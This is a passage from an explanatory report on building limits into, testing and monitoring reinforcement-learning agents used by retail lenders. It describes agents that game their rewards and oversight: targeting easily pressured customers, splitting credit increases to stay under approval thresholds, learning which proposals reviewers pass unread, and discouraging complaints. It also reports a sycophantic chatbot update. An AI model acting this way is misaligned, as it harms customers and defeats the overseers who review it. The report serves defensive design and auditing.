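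Industry is also divided. Some members of TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, would welcome worked examples of how the rules apply. Others insist that any clarification should respond to a clearly defined problem backed by evidence, according to the group's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. The Financial Services Consumer Panel has called for an FCA investigation of bias, which could supply some of that evidence.

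The FCA could settle much of the dispute by requiring a sample of firms to hand over their agents' logs. For each customer, the regulator would need to know which actions the agent could have taken, which one it chose, what data it used and what happened to the customer over the following year. It could then check whether agents put more pressure on people who give in more easily, and whether those people end up worse off. It should also ask whether each firm had already noticed the problem and what it did about it.

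The case for new rules would be weak if firms had mostly found and corrected such patterns themselves. The case for a specific rule would be much stronger if the FCA found the patterns in firms whose own monitoring reports looked healthy. Such a rule might follow the renewal-price ban and require firms to give two customers with the same needs and risk the same terms, deadlines and ease of leaving, however differently they respond to pressure. The case would also depend on how long it takes to stop a harmful pattern under the existing rules. In insurance, more than three years passed between the start of the FCA's study in 2018 and the ban in 2022.

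## Building limits into the agent

A lender can forbid its agent to vary urgency according to how easily a customer gives in, but the rule has no effect until the software enforces it. Designers can restrict the agent's actions or data, penalise it for harm, keep it close to a policy that people have reviewed, or require a person's approval. Each method leaves gaps that another may cover.

### Restricting the actions

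The simplest limit is a list of what the agent may do. The software can remove barred options before the agent chooses (action masking), or a separate program can check each choice and replace a barred one (a shield). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both among the methods of safe RL. If countdown clocks are not on the list, the agent cannot send one, even while it is exploring or if the firm has chosen the reward badly.

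A language model can produce too many different replies to list. A firm using one could restrict it to approved wording for fees, deadlines and terms, and use the filters and penalties described earlier for the rest.

A price band works only if it is narrow enough to affect prices. Khraishi and Okhrati limited one of their comparison methods to interest rates between 2.5% and 12.5%, and found that neither limit made any difference. In the earlier pricing example, a band of £280 to £400 would still let the lender charge £80 more to borrowers who didn't compare prices. A ceiling of £320 would reduce that £80 to £20, and would reduce the gap between the two groups' average prices from £24 to £6.

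Small permitted increases can also add up to a large one. In *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, the agents could leave a customer's limit unchanged or raise it by up to 40% at a time. The simulated customers, modelled on higher-risk German cardholders, started with limits of €100 to €500. After 24 months, limits stood at about €8,800 under one agent and €8,400 under the other. Ten rises of 40% turn €300 into almost €8,700, so a designer also needs to cap the total rise over a year.

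An agent restricted to a fixed list of actions can't discover a helpful one that nobody put on the list. But restrictions can make a system acceptable to the people who have to run it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a budget hotel chain that deployed RL only after reducing the agent's action to a single discount its managers could interpret.

### Restricting the data

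Designers can also limit the customer data the agent can use. A lender might include income, existing debts and products held, but exclude balance checks, phone battery level and the hour at which someone opens the app. This makes targeting less precise, although the remaining fields may still reveal which customers give in easily.

Removing customer data can make customers worse off if the agent can still take a harmful action. If the lender in the original loan example removed all customer data, the agent would have to send everyone the same offer. It would choose the urgent offer because more customers accept it overall. All 10,000 customers would then get the countdown clock, and total customer value would fall from £35,000 to £25,500.

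Some sensitive fields also help the agent avoid harm. An agent without data on missed payments may offer more credit to someone already in difficulty. A sensible test for including a field is whether it bears on the customer's needs, the cost of serving them or what they can afford. The team that checks the agent should keep access to the excluded fields, since it may need them to detect targeting.

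### Putting a price on harm

Where an action is useful but sometimes harmful, the firm can subtract a penalty from the reward each time harm occurs. In the original loan example, every one of the 500 who accepted the urgent offer lost money. Suppose instead that they regret 60% of urgent acceptances and 10% of plain ones. An acceptance earns one point, and a regretted acceptance costs λ points. The expected reward from each offer is then:

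Urgent: 0.40 − (0.40 × 0.60)λ = 0.40 − 0.24λ

Plain: 0.10 − (0.10 × 0.10)λ = 0.10 − 0.01λ

The agent drops the urgent offer only if 0.23λ is greater than 0.30, which means λ must exceed 1.30. If a firm only cancels the credit for a regretted sale, which is the same as setting λ to 1, the urgent offer still earns 0.16 points, against 0.09 for the plain one. Many firms would think that penalty was enough.

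If the lender records only half of all regrets, the penalty λ must exceed 2.61, and if it records a tenth, λ must exceed 13. The lender can't just choose a huge penalty, because with full recording any penalty above 10 gives even the plain offer a negative value. An agent that could choose to make no offer would then offer these customers nothing, although they are happy with 90% of their plain acceptances. A penalty of 5 would work as long as the lender records at least 26% of regrets. The lender could estimate that share by surveying a random sample of borrowers. It should also keep the agent away from complaint handling, where it could reduce its penalties by discouraging complaints.

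Penalties go out of date when profits change. If an acceptance is worth £40 to the lender, the penalty must exceed £52 to stop the agent from making the urgent offer, so a penalty of £60 is enough. If the lender's margin rises and an acceptance becomes worth £60, the penalty must exceed £78, and £60 is no longer enough.

The penalty also has to measure harm to the customer. *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty when customers leave the bank, based on the future profit the bank might lose. This discourages treatment that drives away profitable customers, but gives little protection to a debtor who can't move to another bank.

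### Setting a limit and letting the price follow

In constrained RL, the firm sets the amount of harm it will tolerate and the training process finds the price. If rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ the harm and d the limit, the agent's task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

E means the expected value, and γ is the discount factor. The usual method combines the two parts using a multiplier λ, which acts as the price of harm:

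min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] − λ(E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured harm − d))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The price rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the lender allows regretted acceptances from at most 5% of the 500. If a share q of them get the urgent offer, the rate of regretted acceptances is 0.01 + 0.23q, which reaches 5% when q is about 17%. The most profitable permitted policy therefore sends the urgent offer to 87 of the 500, chosen at random. At that point λ is 1.30, as before, because each further regretted acceptance would bring the lender 1.30 more acceptances.

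The agent uses up the whole allowance because it incurs no penalty for harm within the limit. Using the clock on 87 vulnerable people would be no more likely to comply with the Consumer Duty than using it on 500, so a lender should bar such tactics outright. Numerical limits are better suited to harm that even careful lending can't eliminate, such as missed repayments.

Adjusting the penalty λ while the agent is dealing with live customers can also cause harm. Suppose the lender measures regret monthly, starts with λ at 0 and sets η to 2, and the agent chooses the offer with the higher reward after the penalty each time λ changes. The agent sends the clock to all 500 customers for four months while λ climbs to 1.52, stops for three months while λ falls to 1.28, and then starts sending it again. Harm averages 5% in the long run, but it is 24% in the months when the agent uses the clock. The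 lender should therefore set the penalty using a simulator or past records before the agent deals with live customers.

Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, applied constrained RL to discount coupons at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They describe a policy by ζ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a with a customer in state s. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of ζ, so a standard linear program can find the best policy that meets every limit in the model. Their method can cap the total budget, the spending on each customer group and the frequency of each action. It can also bar particular actions in particular states and guarantee each group a minimum number of offers. Each limit has a multiplier, or shadow price, which measures how much long-term value managers would gain by relaxing that limit slightly. A shadow price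 of zero means the limit isn't changing what the agent does.

The researchers trained the policy on 52 weeks of data and evaluated it on the next 16, with eight types of customer and two actions, coupon or no coupon. They estimated that, at the historical coupon rate, the policy raised customers' lifetime value to the company by 19% over the previous policy and 8% over one that considered only immediate reward. They did not test it on live customers. The estimates assume that the records include everything that affected both who got a coupon and how people then behaved.

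The results concern a limit on coupons, so they don't show how well a limit on customer harm would work. The agent favoured new riders because coupons helped them form a habit, which increased their long-term value. A lender's agent could build a borrowing habit in the same way while staying within its marketing budget, so it would still need the remedies described earlier for influence incentives.

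### Average harm, harm to groups and worst cases

A limit on average harm can still allow severe harm to a few people. Suppose the other 9,500 customers also regret 10% of the loans they accept without the clock. If the agent sends the clock only to the 500, the 9,500 regret 95 acceptances and the 500 regret 120, for a total of 215 in 10,000, or 2.15%. The lender could meet a limit of 2.5% even though 24% of the 500 customers regretted accepting a loan.

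Applying the same 2.5% limit to the 500 alone would cut the number who receive the clock to about 33. But the lender must know which customers to group together. If it set a limit for each of ten regions, and the 500 were spread evenly across them, every region would be at 2.15%, within the limit.

The agent can dilute the regret rate among people who receive the clock, which weakens a limit on that rate, although such a limit looks more promising. If ordinary customers also regret 10% of their urgent acceptances, the agent can bring the rate among recipients down to 2.5% by sending the clock to about 6,700 ordinary customers along with the 500. It loses about 67 acceptances from ordinary customers who dislike the clock but keeps the 150 extra from the 500, a net gain of about 83.

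*Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes limits on expected harm, on the probability of harm and on harm in each state. The last kind suits this problem because an agent can target people only by differences it can see in their records. But most of the thousands of possible states will contain too few customers to measure harm. The lender can approximate a limit on each state by ranking customers by how much the agent expects urgency to raise their chance of accepting, then applying the limit to the top 5%. In the loan example, this identifies the 500 susceptible customers without the lender having to know why they are susceptible.

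A limit on the worst cases uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. If L is a customer's loss and the fraction is 1 − α, then

CVaR = min over z of { z + E[max(0, L − z)] / (1 − α) }

*Adaptive Insurance Reserving with CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (2025) gives this form because it suits machine learning. In the original loan example, the targeted policy would pass a rule that customers must gain on average, because it left them £3.50 better off on average, even though 200 of the 10,000 lost £300. For the worst 5% of outcomes, the minimum is at z = 0, where the expected loss is £6. Dividing by 0.05 gives a CVaR of £120, compared with zero under the plain offer.

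CVaR prevents other people's gains from hiding large losses, but it doesn't show who bears them. If the same 200 losses were scattered at random across all customers, the figure would still be £120. A lender worried about targeting therefore needs a group limit as well. Researchers have also used CVaR to protect firms. *ClauseLens* (Dong and Finlay, 2025), for example, applies it to the pricing of reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own risks. A team that adapts such a method to protect customers has to measure the customer's loss instead of the firm's.

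### Staying close to a reviewed policy

A firm can start from a policy that people have reviewed and penalise the agent for departing from it. One common method multiplies the reviewed policy's probability of each action by e^(value/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β keeps the agent closer to the reviewed policy. If the reviewed policy never sends a countdown clock, the new policy won't either.

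The method protects customers less if the reviewed policy includes the clock. Suppose the reviewed policy was a trial that sent the clock to a random 10% of all customers, and β is 0.1. The agent then sends it to 69% of the 500 and 9% of everyone else. Overall use rises only from 10% to 12%, so a report on average distance from the reviewed policy would look reassuring. The firm also needs to measure the distance within small segments.

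Small permitted changes can also accumulate across releases. If each release can raise prices by up to 15%, an interest rate of 6% can reach 10.5% after four releases. Comparing each release with both the original reviewed policy and the previous version would reveal the total increase.

Conservative offline methods stay close to the actions in past records. In the car-loan study by Khraishi and Okhrati, the conservative agent's rates differed from the lender's historical rates by less than 15% on average, compared with 24% for a conventional profit-maximising method. The conventional method had the higher estimated gain, at 34%, but it made a 7% loss under another plausible model of applicants' behaviour. The conservative agent showed a gain under every model. In simulated tests, the conventional method achieved almost 100% of the best possible profit when its model of demand was exactly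 right, and the conservative agent achieved 91%. When customer segments responded to price in different ways, the conventional method achieved 83% and the conservative agent 86%. Staying close to past rates therefore protected the lender against a wrong model but gave up some profit when the model was right.

Training an agent to stay close to a firm's past decisions doesn't protect customers from harmful practices already in the records. If an insurer used to charge loyal customers more at renewal, an agent trained to stay near its old prices would learn to do the same.

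Two papers on conservative agents in debt collection report mixed results, and neither shows how debtors fared. *Adversarial Conservative Alternating Q-Learning for Credit Card Debt Collection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports live A/B tests at the Bank of Shanghai in which a conservative agent raised the debt recovery rate by at least 6%. In *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning*, a conservative agent only matched a bank's existing rules overall, and ordinary Q-learning generally did worse than the rules. The conservative agent did significantly better on instalment loans, but its results were weaker on credit cards and overdrafts, perhaps because RL gives priority to higher-value cases. Approving it for all three products together would have missed that difference.

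*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found no confirmed production system that uses conservative Q-learning as an unconstrained, standalone controller. In the one deployment it describes, the learner adjusts the settings of an existing bidding policy, and the company deploys only those settings. The survey lists finance as tested only on historical data, which looks too pessimistic given the Bank of Shanghai trial. A lender could still copy the cautious design of the bidding example by having the agent tune a few numbers inside a rule that staff already understand.

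### Batch release and continual learning

A firm that trains its agent offline can freeze each version and review it before release, so reviewers examine the same policy that will be used with customers. The main weakness is that the firm has to judge the new policy using data from decisions made under the old one.

*JUBILEE* shows how estimating a policy's value from logged decisions can go wrong. In its simulated loans, collectors contacted difficult cases more often, for reasons missing from the records, so contact looked less effective than it was. Methods that relied on the logs undervalued a policy of home visits by about a fifth. Several of them agreed closely with one another, so their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right. When the researchers measured value in cash collected, home visits were the best policy available, but the log-based methods missed this in nearly every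 run. Using only decisions that the simulator had assigned at random avoided the large error, but made the uncertainty range about three times as wide. The simulator isn't calibrated to any real lender, and its cash measure leaves out the cost of the visits and their effect on borrowers.

The table compares this arrangement with an agent that keeps learning after release.

| | Keeps learning after release | Frozen between reviews |
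|---|---|---|
| New fraud or arrears pattern | Can adjust within days | Waits for a release or manual override |
| Testing before release | Covers only the starting version | Covers the version customers meet |
| Explaining an old decision | Needs a saved copy of the agent from that moment | Needs the version number and the customer's data |
| New harmful tactic | Can affect customers before anyone reviews it | Reviewers can catch it before release, if they look for it |

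In the loan example, about 100 frequent balance-checkers were enough for the agent to learn that urgency worked on them. If the lender contacts 50 of them a week, a continually learning agent can find the tactic in two weeks, about 11 weeks before a quarterly review. But if the lender's funding costs jump the day after a release, a pricing agent frozen between releases could quote loss-making rates for three months.

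The lender can deal with that by adding funding costs through a fixed formula outside the agent, and by keeping a switch that restores an earlier version. It could also let the agent keep learning about minor choices, such as whether to send a reminder at 10 a.m. or 4 p.m., while freezing prices, wording and targeting. This seems better for most retail lending, because loan outcomes take months to appear and an agent that updated faster would learn mainly from clicks and acceptances. The case for continual learning is stronger in fraud detection, because criminals change their methods quickly.

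A bandit that selects among policies can change how customers are treated even if each policy is frozen, so it needs reviewing too. *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025) describes one that evaluated and selected among discount policies in live operation at a large financial institution. The system gave lower average discounts and collected more than established baselines. This benefited the institution, but a lower discount also means that the debtor pays more.

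### Human approval

Some actions matter too much to leave to the agent, even when its policy is frozen. Mills expects firms to automate more of their routine, easily reversed work and to apply stronger controls to actions that are high in value or materially affect a customer. A payment reminder could go out automatically, while a large credit-limit increase or a refusal to reduce someone's repayments would need a person's approval. Staff can approve actions in advance, supervise them as they happen or review only the exceptions, but reviewing afterwards is a poor safeguard for actions the firm can't undo.

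Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 limit increases a month and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the lender sends only the riskiest 200 to a reviewer, that falls to about 17 hours. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the system's output.

Lack of information is a particular problem when reviewers check targeting. A reviewer who sees one urgent loan offer may find nothing wrong with it, because the harm lies in which customers the agent sends it to. The reviewer also needs to see what the agent would have offered a similar customer who was less responsive to pressure, and how often it makes the urgent offer across the whole customer base.

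A long-horizon agent can also learn to avoid review. If increases above £1,000 need approval and reviewers reject some of them, three increases of £900 may earn more reward than one of £2,700. The threshold should therefore apply to the total increase over a year. The lender shouldn't reward the agent for winning approval, since the agent could learn which proposals reviewers tend to approve with little scrutiny.

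A high approval rate might mean that the agent proposes sensible actions or that reviewers have stopped reading. The lender can find out which by occasionally adding proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject.

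## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Limits built into an agent stop only the harms its designers anticipated. To find other harms, a firm has to test each version before release, then keep comparing it with a policy the firm already understands. The cheapest test uses only old records.

### Estimating the new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, needs four items for each contact: the customer's data x, the action a, the result r, and the probability π₀(a | x) with which the old policy chose that action. Over n contacts, the estimated value of a new policy π is

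V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

The ratio in brackets is a weight that gives a contact more influence if the new policy would choose the action taken more often than the old one did. Suppose the old policy sent plain offers 80% of the time and urgent ones 20%, while the new policy would send plain offers 40% of the time and urgent ones 60%.

| Customer | Offer sent | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Lender's profit | Customer's gain |
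|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | £24 | £60 |
| B | Urgent | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | £30 | −£60 |
| C | Plain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | £0 | £0 |

The estimated profit per customer is (0.5 × 24 + 3 × 30 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 3 = £34, compared with £18 under the old policy. With the same weights, the estimated average gain for customers is (0.5 × 60 − 3 × 60 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 3 = −£50, compared with zero under the old policy. A lender that applied the formula only to profit would release this policy, so lenders should also apply the formula to every customer outcome they record.

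Three customers are far too few, and B dominates both results. If B had refused the offer, the estimated profit would be £4. Large datasets have the same weakness when the old policy rarely took an action. If the old policy sent an urgent offer to a certain kind of customer 1% of the time and the new policy would always send one, each of those contacts gets a weight of 100. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

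More data can't correct the estimate of a new policy's results if the old policy never took one of the new policy's actions. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the estimation formula then omits the expected result of the untried action. Suppose the new policy would send a countdown clock to 60% of customers, costing each recipient £20 on average, and the old policy never sent one. The estimate leaves out an average loss of £12 per customer, so the new policy looks safer than it is.

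Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to handle untried actions: barring them, estimating their results from similar cases, and limiting how often the new policy can use them. They found the third particularly effective for learning a good policy. A firm worried about harm should be stricter and bar an untried action until it has tested it in a small trial.

The method is also less reliable for agents that plan over many contacts, because the weights multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action in each of twelve monthly contacts, that customer's weight is about 130. For such an agent, old records may give a useful check on the next action or two but little evidence about a year of treatment.

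Unrecorded reasons for past decisions cause a different error, as in the *JUBILEE* debt-collection simulation, where collectors contacted difficult cases more often. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a check called sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst sets a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could have affected the decisions and results, then calculates the range of values the new policy might have. If that range includes serious harm to customers, the lender needs better data before release. The error doesn't arise if software made every past choice from recorded data and logged the probability of each choice, but it returns when staff override the software.

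### Simulated customers

A simulation can test actions that the old policy never took. It should include customers who are recently bereaved, behind on bills, confused about interest or easily pressured. The firm should simulate perhaps 1,000 customers in each group, even if the group is rare among its real customers, so it can measure each group's outcomes separately.

The simulation's results depend on the firm's assumptions about how these customers behave, so the firm should vary those assumptions and record when the agent's treatment of customers changes. In the original loan example, the urgent offer became the agent's best choice for a segment once about 3% of its members gave in easily. If the agent will keep learning or the firm will retrain it, the simulation should also run several rounds of training, because a test of the first version is weak evidence of how later versions will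 behave.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) show why the person or model judging the results needs to know the customer's circumstances. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about money and health. Professionals in finance and healthcare wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A separate language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

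For highly vulnerable people, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. Advice to fix a mortgage for five years, for instance, could suit a couple with steady jobs but be expensive for someone about to separate and sell the house. For people with medium vulnerability, ratings of the financial answers hardly changed.

The researchers then added up to five personal details to the questions, choosing either those that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to disclose. Neither set closed the gap. A bank therefore can't assume that vulnerable customers will tell its chat agent enough to get safe advice. The exact scores may be unreliable because the researchers did not validate the model's ratings against human experts. Despite this limitation, the judge should see the simulated customer's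 full circumstances, even if the agent doesn't.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the firm gives the agent two customer records that differ in one trait and compares the agent's actions. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the firm can compare the probability of each one directly. If raising a customer's weekly balance checks from two to twelve increases the chance of an urgent offer from 5% to 95%, the firm has found before release that the agent targets customers who check their balances often.

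Researchers test language models in the same way, usually by changing names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious job candidates whose profiles differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White people. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

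That result does not show that the models are fair, because the test could miss small biases. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the test's sensitivity by planting artificial biases in the triage rankings. It recovered a large one almost exactly but could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. In lending, the test could not rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid. A firm should also plant known biases in its own tests, because a clean result is evidence only against biases the test could have detected.

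The design of the test can also hide or create differences. When the models ranked four copies of the same application under different names, they always ranked them equally. They usually described the request as a fairness test when asked afterwards what it was for. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how the models would treat different customers. Vohra and Ravikiran got more useful results by also varying the quality of the applications and balancing the names across them. Even then, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by at least as much as any demographic effect they measured, so testers also need to rotate the order.

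A lender should also test for bias using several cues for each group, such as names, dialect and explicit statements. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed both the size and direction of the measured bias.

A paired test can also miss bias that works through other variables. Changing only the customer's name would not reveal the £40 district surcharge described earlier, because both records in each pair would have the same address. The firm should also run tests that change traits together in realistic combinations, such as name, district and employer. These tests make it harder to tell which trait caused a difference, but they better reflect the customers the agent deals with.

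### Keeping a comparison group after release

When the firm releases the agent, it should keep a random group of customers on a fixed policy that people have reviewed. This separates the agent's effect from outside events. If interest rates fall and more people borrow, acceptances will rise in both groups, but if acceptances rise only among the agent's customers, the agent is probably the cause.

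Customers should stay in the same group for as long as the outcome takes to appear. Someone who switches groups every month may carry a habit learned under the agent into the comparison group. The fixed policy must be acceptable in itself, and the firm should end the comparison early if either policy is clearly worse for customers.

Suppose the lender in the original loan example keeps 10% of its 10,000 customers on plain offers. This comparison group should include about 50 of the 500 customers who give in easily, and about five of those 50 would accept. Under the agent, about 180 of the other 450 would accept. A difference that large is easy to see, but comparing rarer outcomes takes much larger groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed payments from 2% to 4%, the lender would need about 1,140 of these customers in each group. It has only 500, so it would have to combine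 several months' results or use a faster measure, such as whether customers understand their repayments.

Three early signs are worth tracking in every segment:

- **Treatment diverges.** The gap widens between the customers who respond most to pressure and everyone else in prices, deadlines or number of contacts.
- **More decisions are undone.** Customers cancel, complain or ask for refunds more often, or staff reverse more of the agent's actions.
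- **Reward rises alone.** Acceptances or revenue increase while understanding, arrears and customers' debt costs do not improve.

None of these signs proves harm. For example, a gap in contacts may arise because some customers asked for reminders. But each sign gives the firm a reason to look at individual cases before the slower outcomes appear.

The firm also has to choose outcome measures that mean the same thing in every group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) how default rates can mislead. If a lender approves everyone whose default risk is below 10%, one group's borrowers may mostly have risks near 2% and another's near 9%. Their default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule. Coots and colleagues instead compared the lender's return after defaults. With accurate pricing, that return should be similar across groups,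 apart from any premium the lender charges for risk.

They applied this test to 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 through a US online platform that automated its approvals and prices. They inferred borrowers' ethnicity and gender from names and location data. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform's target returns did not explain these gaps. The researchers concluded that the platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, which gave Black borrowers relatively favourable prices.

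This test would be useful for checking whether an agent charges more to people who rarely compare lenders, because the extra £80 in the earlier example would appear as a higher return for the same risk. But the test covers only people who received loans and measures the lender's profit, so it can't show whether borrowers were better off.

### Why averages and small samples miss targeted harm

Suppose 2% of a lender's 10,000 customers complain in a normal month, or 200 people. Then 500 customers receive an urgent offer with a countdown clock. It harms 200 of them, and one in ten of those harmed complains, which raises the total to 220 complaints. Chance alone would produce a total that high about one month in twelve, so nobody investigates. But among the 500 customers who received the offer, complaints rise from 10 to 30, which would almost never happen by chance.

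Reading a random sample of conversations can fail in the same way. The CMA's guidance calls for regular human checks but gives no sample size. If the agent harms a share p of customers, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations include none of theirs is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of customers affected | Chance that 50 contacts include none | Contacts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
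| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every case. If the agent affects 2% of customers and the reviewer recognises only half the cases, the reviewer needs to review 299 contacts for a 95% chance of spotting one. In the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to target 2% of users, and public benchmarks did not detect this.

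The lender can find the harm by reviewing far fewer contacts if it looks where the agent differs most from the fixed policy. For each contact, it compares the probability that each policy would take the recorded action, then reviews the contacts with the largest differences. In the loan example, these are the 500 urgent offers. Since 40% of the recipients accepted and lost money, reviewing six of these contacts at random gives a 95% chance of including a harmed customer. The same chance would require 149 contacts chosen from all customers.

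In practice, many differences are harmless, such as sending a reminder in the afternoon instead of the morning. Suppose the 1,000 contacts with the largest differences include 160 of the 200 harmed customers. A reviewer would still need to check only 18 of those contacts, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmed customer. For a chat agent, the lender can compare how likely each reply is under the tuned model and under the original one. A reassurance about fees that has become 50 times more likely deserves human review, even if it sounds harmless.

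This method misses harm that both policies cause, so the firm should reserve part of the sample for contacts chosen at random. To estimate how common the harm is overall, the firm must also weight each reviewed contact by one divided by its chance of selection. Otherwise it will greatly overstate the problem.

### Late outcomes, unrecorded vulnerability and deferential reviewers

When outcomes take time to appear, a growing business can look healthier than it is. Suppose a lender has 1,000 loans that are a year old, of which 6% have defaulted, and 4,000 new loans, of which 1% have. The overall default rate is 2%, because most of the loans have had little time to default. The lender should compare loans from each version of the agent at the same age, such as three, six and twelve months after signing. It can stop a release because of problems at three months, but it can't conclude from good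 results at that age that the loans will be safe at twelve months.

Firms also fail to record much of their customers' vulnerability. Suppose 1,000 of a firm's 10,000 customers are vulnerable, but it has flagged only 200 of them. If the agent harms 20% of vulnerable customers and 2% of the others, the firm's report would show harm to 20% of flagged customers and 3.5% of everyone else. That 3.5% includes 160 vulnerable customers, four times as many as were harmed in the flagged group.

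The firm can get closer to the true figures by interviewing a random sample of customers about their circumstances and what happened after the agent contacted them. It should try hard to reach people who don't reply, since someone avoiding calls about debt is less likely to answer a survey. It can also compare outcomes between customers who respond more and less strongly to pressure, which it can do even if nobody has recorded a vulnerability.

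To keep reviewers from deferring to the agent, the firm can ask them to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or show them unlabelled replies from the agent and the fixed policy in random order. Both methods take longer than approving the agent's decision, so they suit a sample of cases better than every case.

Independent judgement helps only if the firm acts on it. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. It then committed to blocking launches over such doubts, even when the measured results look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which previously had none.

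### Stopping rules and records

A firm should decide before release what will make it stop the agent, because a team that has just seen revenue rise can easily find reasons to wait another month. Each stopping rule needs a measure, a threshold, a deadline and a named person who can act without the sales team's approval. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed false deadline or false statement about a fee | Switch all customers to the fixed policy the same day |
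| Urgent offers reach the most responsive 5% of customers at 1.5 times the rate for others | Stop further learning and investigate within a week |
| Cancellations or complaints in a segment exceed the comparison group's by a preset margin | Return that segment to the fixed policy |
| Reward rises by 10% over three months with no improvement in customer outcomes | Release no new version until the team explains the rise |

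Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Reducing the chance to about 0.4% per check keeps the total below 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect. If returning to plain offers has little downside, the lender should accept more false alarms. A stricter threshold makes sense when stopping the agent would hurt customers, for example if it arranges payment holidays.

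To reconstruct a decision, the firm needs the customer's data as they stood at the time, because details such as income may have changed since. It also needs the version of the agent's policy, the permitted actions with their probabilities, the action taken and whether it was exploratory. The record should also include the exact wording and screen the customer saw, any change by staff, and what happened next. For a language model, the firm should save the full instructions and reply, because running the model again may produce different text and the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

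Mills notes that consumers may be harmed before they are aware of it. The firm therefore has to keep these records long enough to investigate late complaints, and limit access to the people who need them.

### Rollback and redress

A firm should practise restoring an earlier version of its agent before it needs to. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday to reduce the model's flattery quickly, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours, even though OpenAI updates its models regularly. A lender that had never rehearsed a rollback could take much longer, especially if its app and call centre used different versions.

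The data that a bad policy produced remains after the lender restores the old policy. Suppose customers who often check their balances accepted 10% of plain offers for nine months and 40% of urgent ones for three. If the lender retrains a model on the whole year without recording which offer each person saw, their acceptance rate appears to be 17.5%. The model would rate these customers as unusually likely to borrow and might send them more loan offers. The lender has to mark the affected records, check every other model that used them, and either exclude the records or account for the offer that produced each response. Records from the comparison group are especially useful because the agent did not produce them.

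Rollback does not undo changes in customers either. In the earlier example of the habit-forming prompt, some customers might keep taking small loans after the prompts stop. In the card-balance example, restoring the plain monthly statement would leave customers with the extra £300 of debt and the interest on it. The lender should follow these customers and the comparison group until the gap between them closes, and offer the affected customers help such as lower limits or a cheaper repayment plan. It should not count this borrowing as natural demand when it trains the next agent.

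Redress should start from the records of whom the agent treated badly. In the loan example, only 20 of the 200 harmed customers complained, so compensating complainants alone would pay £6,000 towards losses of £60,000. The lender should contact all 200 without waiting for complaints. The comparison group shows only how many of them would have accepted a plain offer anyway, not which ones, so it would be unreasonable to make each customer prove that the countdown clock caused their decision.

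As well as paying compensation, the lender may need to correct credit records, cancel unpaid interest or let customers leave a product without charge. If the agent wrongly refused people, the lender should invite them to apply again and consider the cost of any more expensive loan they took instead. As with complaints, it should not use the agent for conversations about redress.

### What published audits and field tests show

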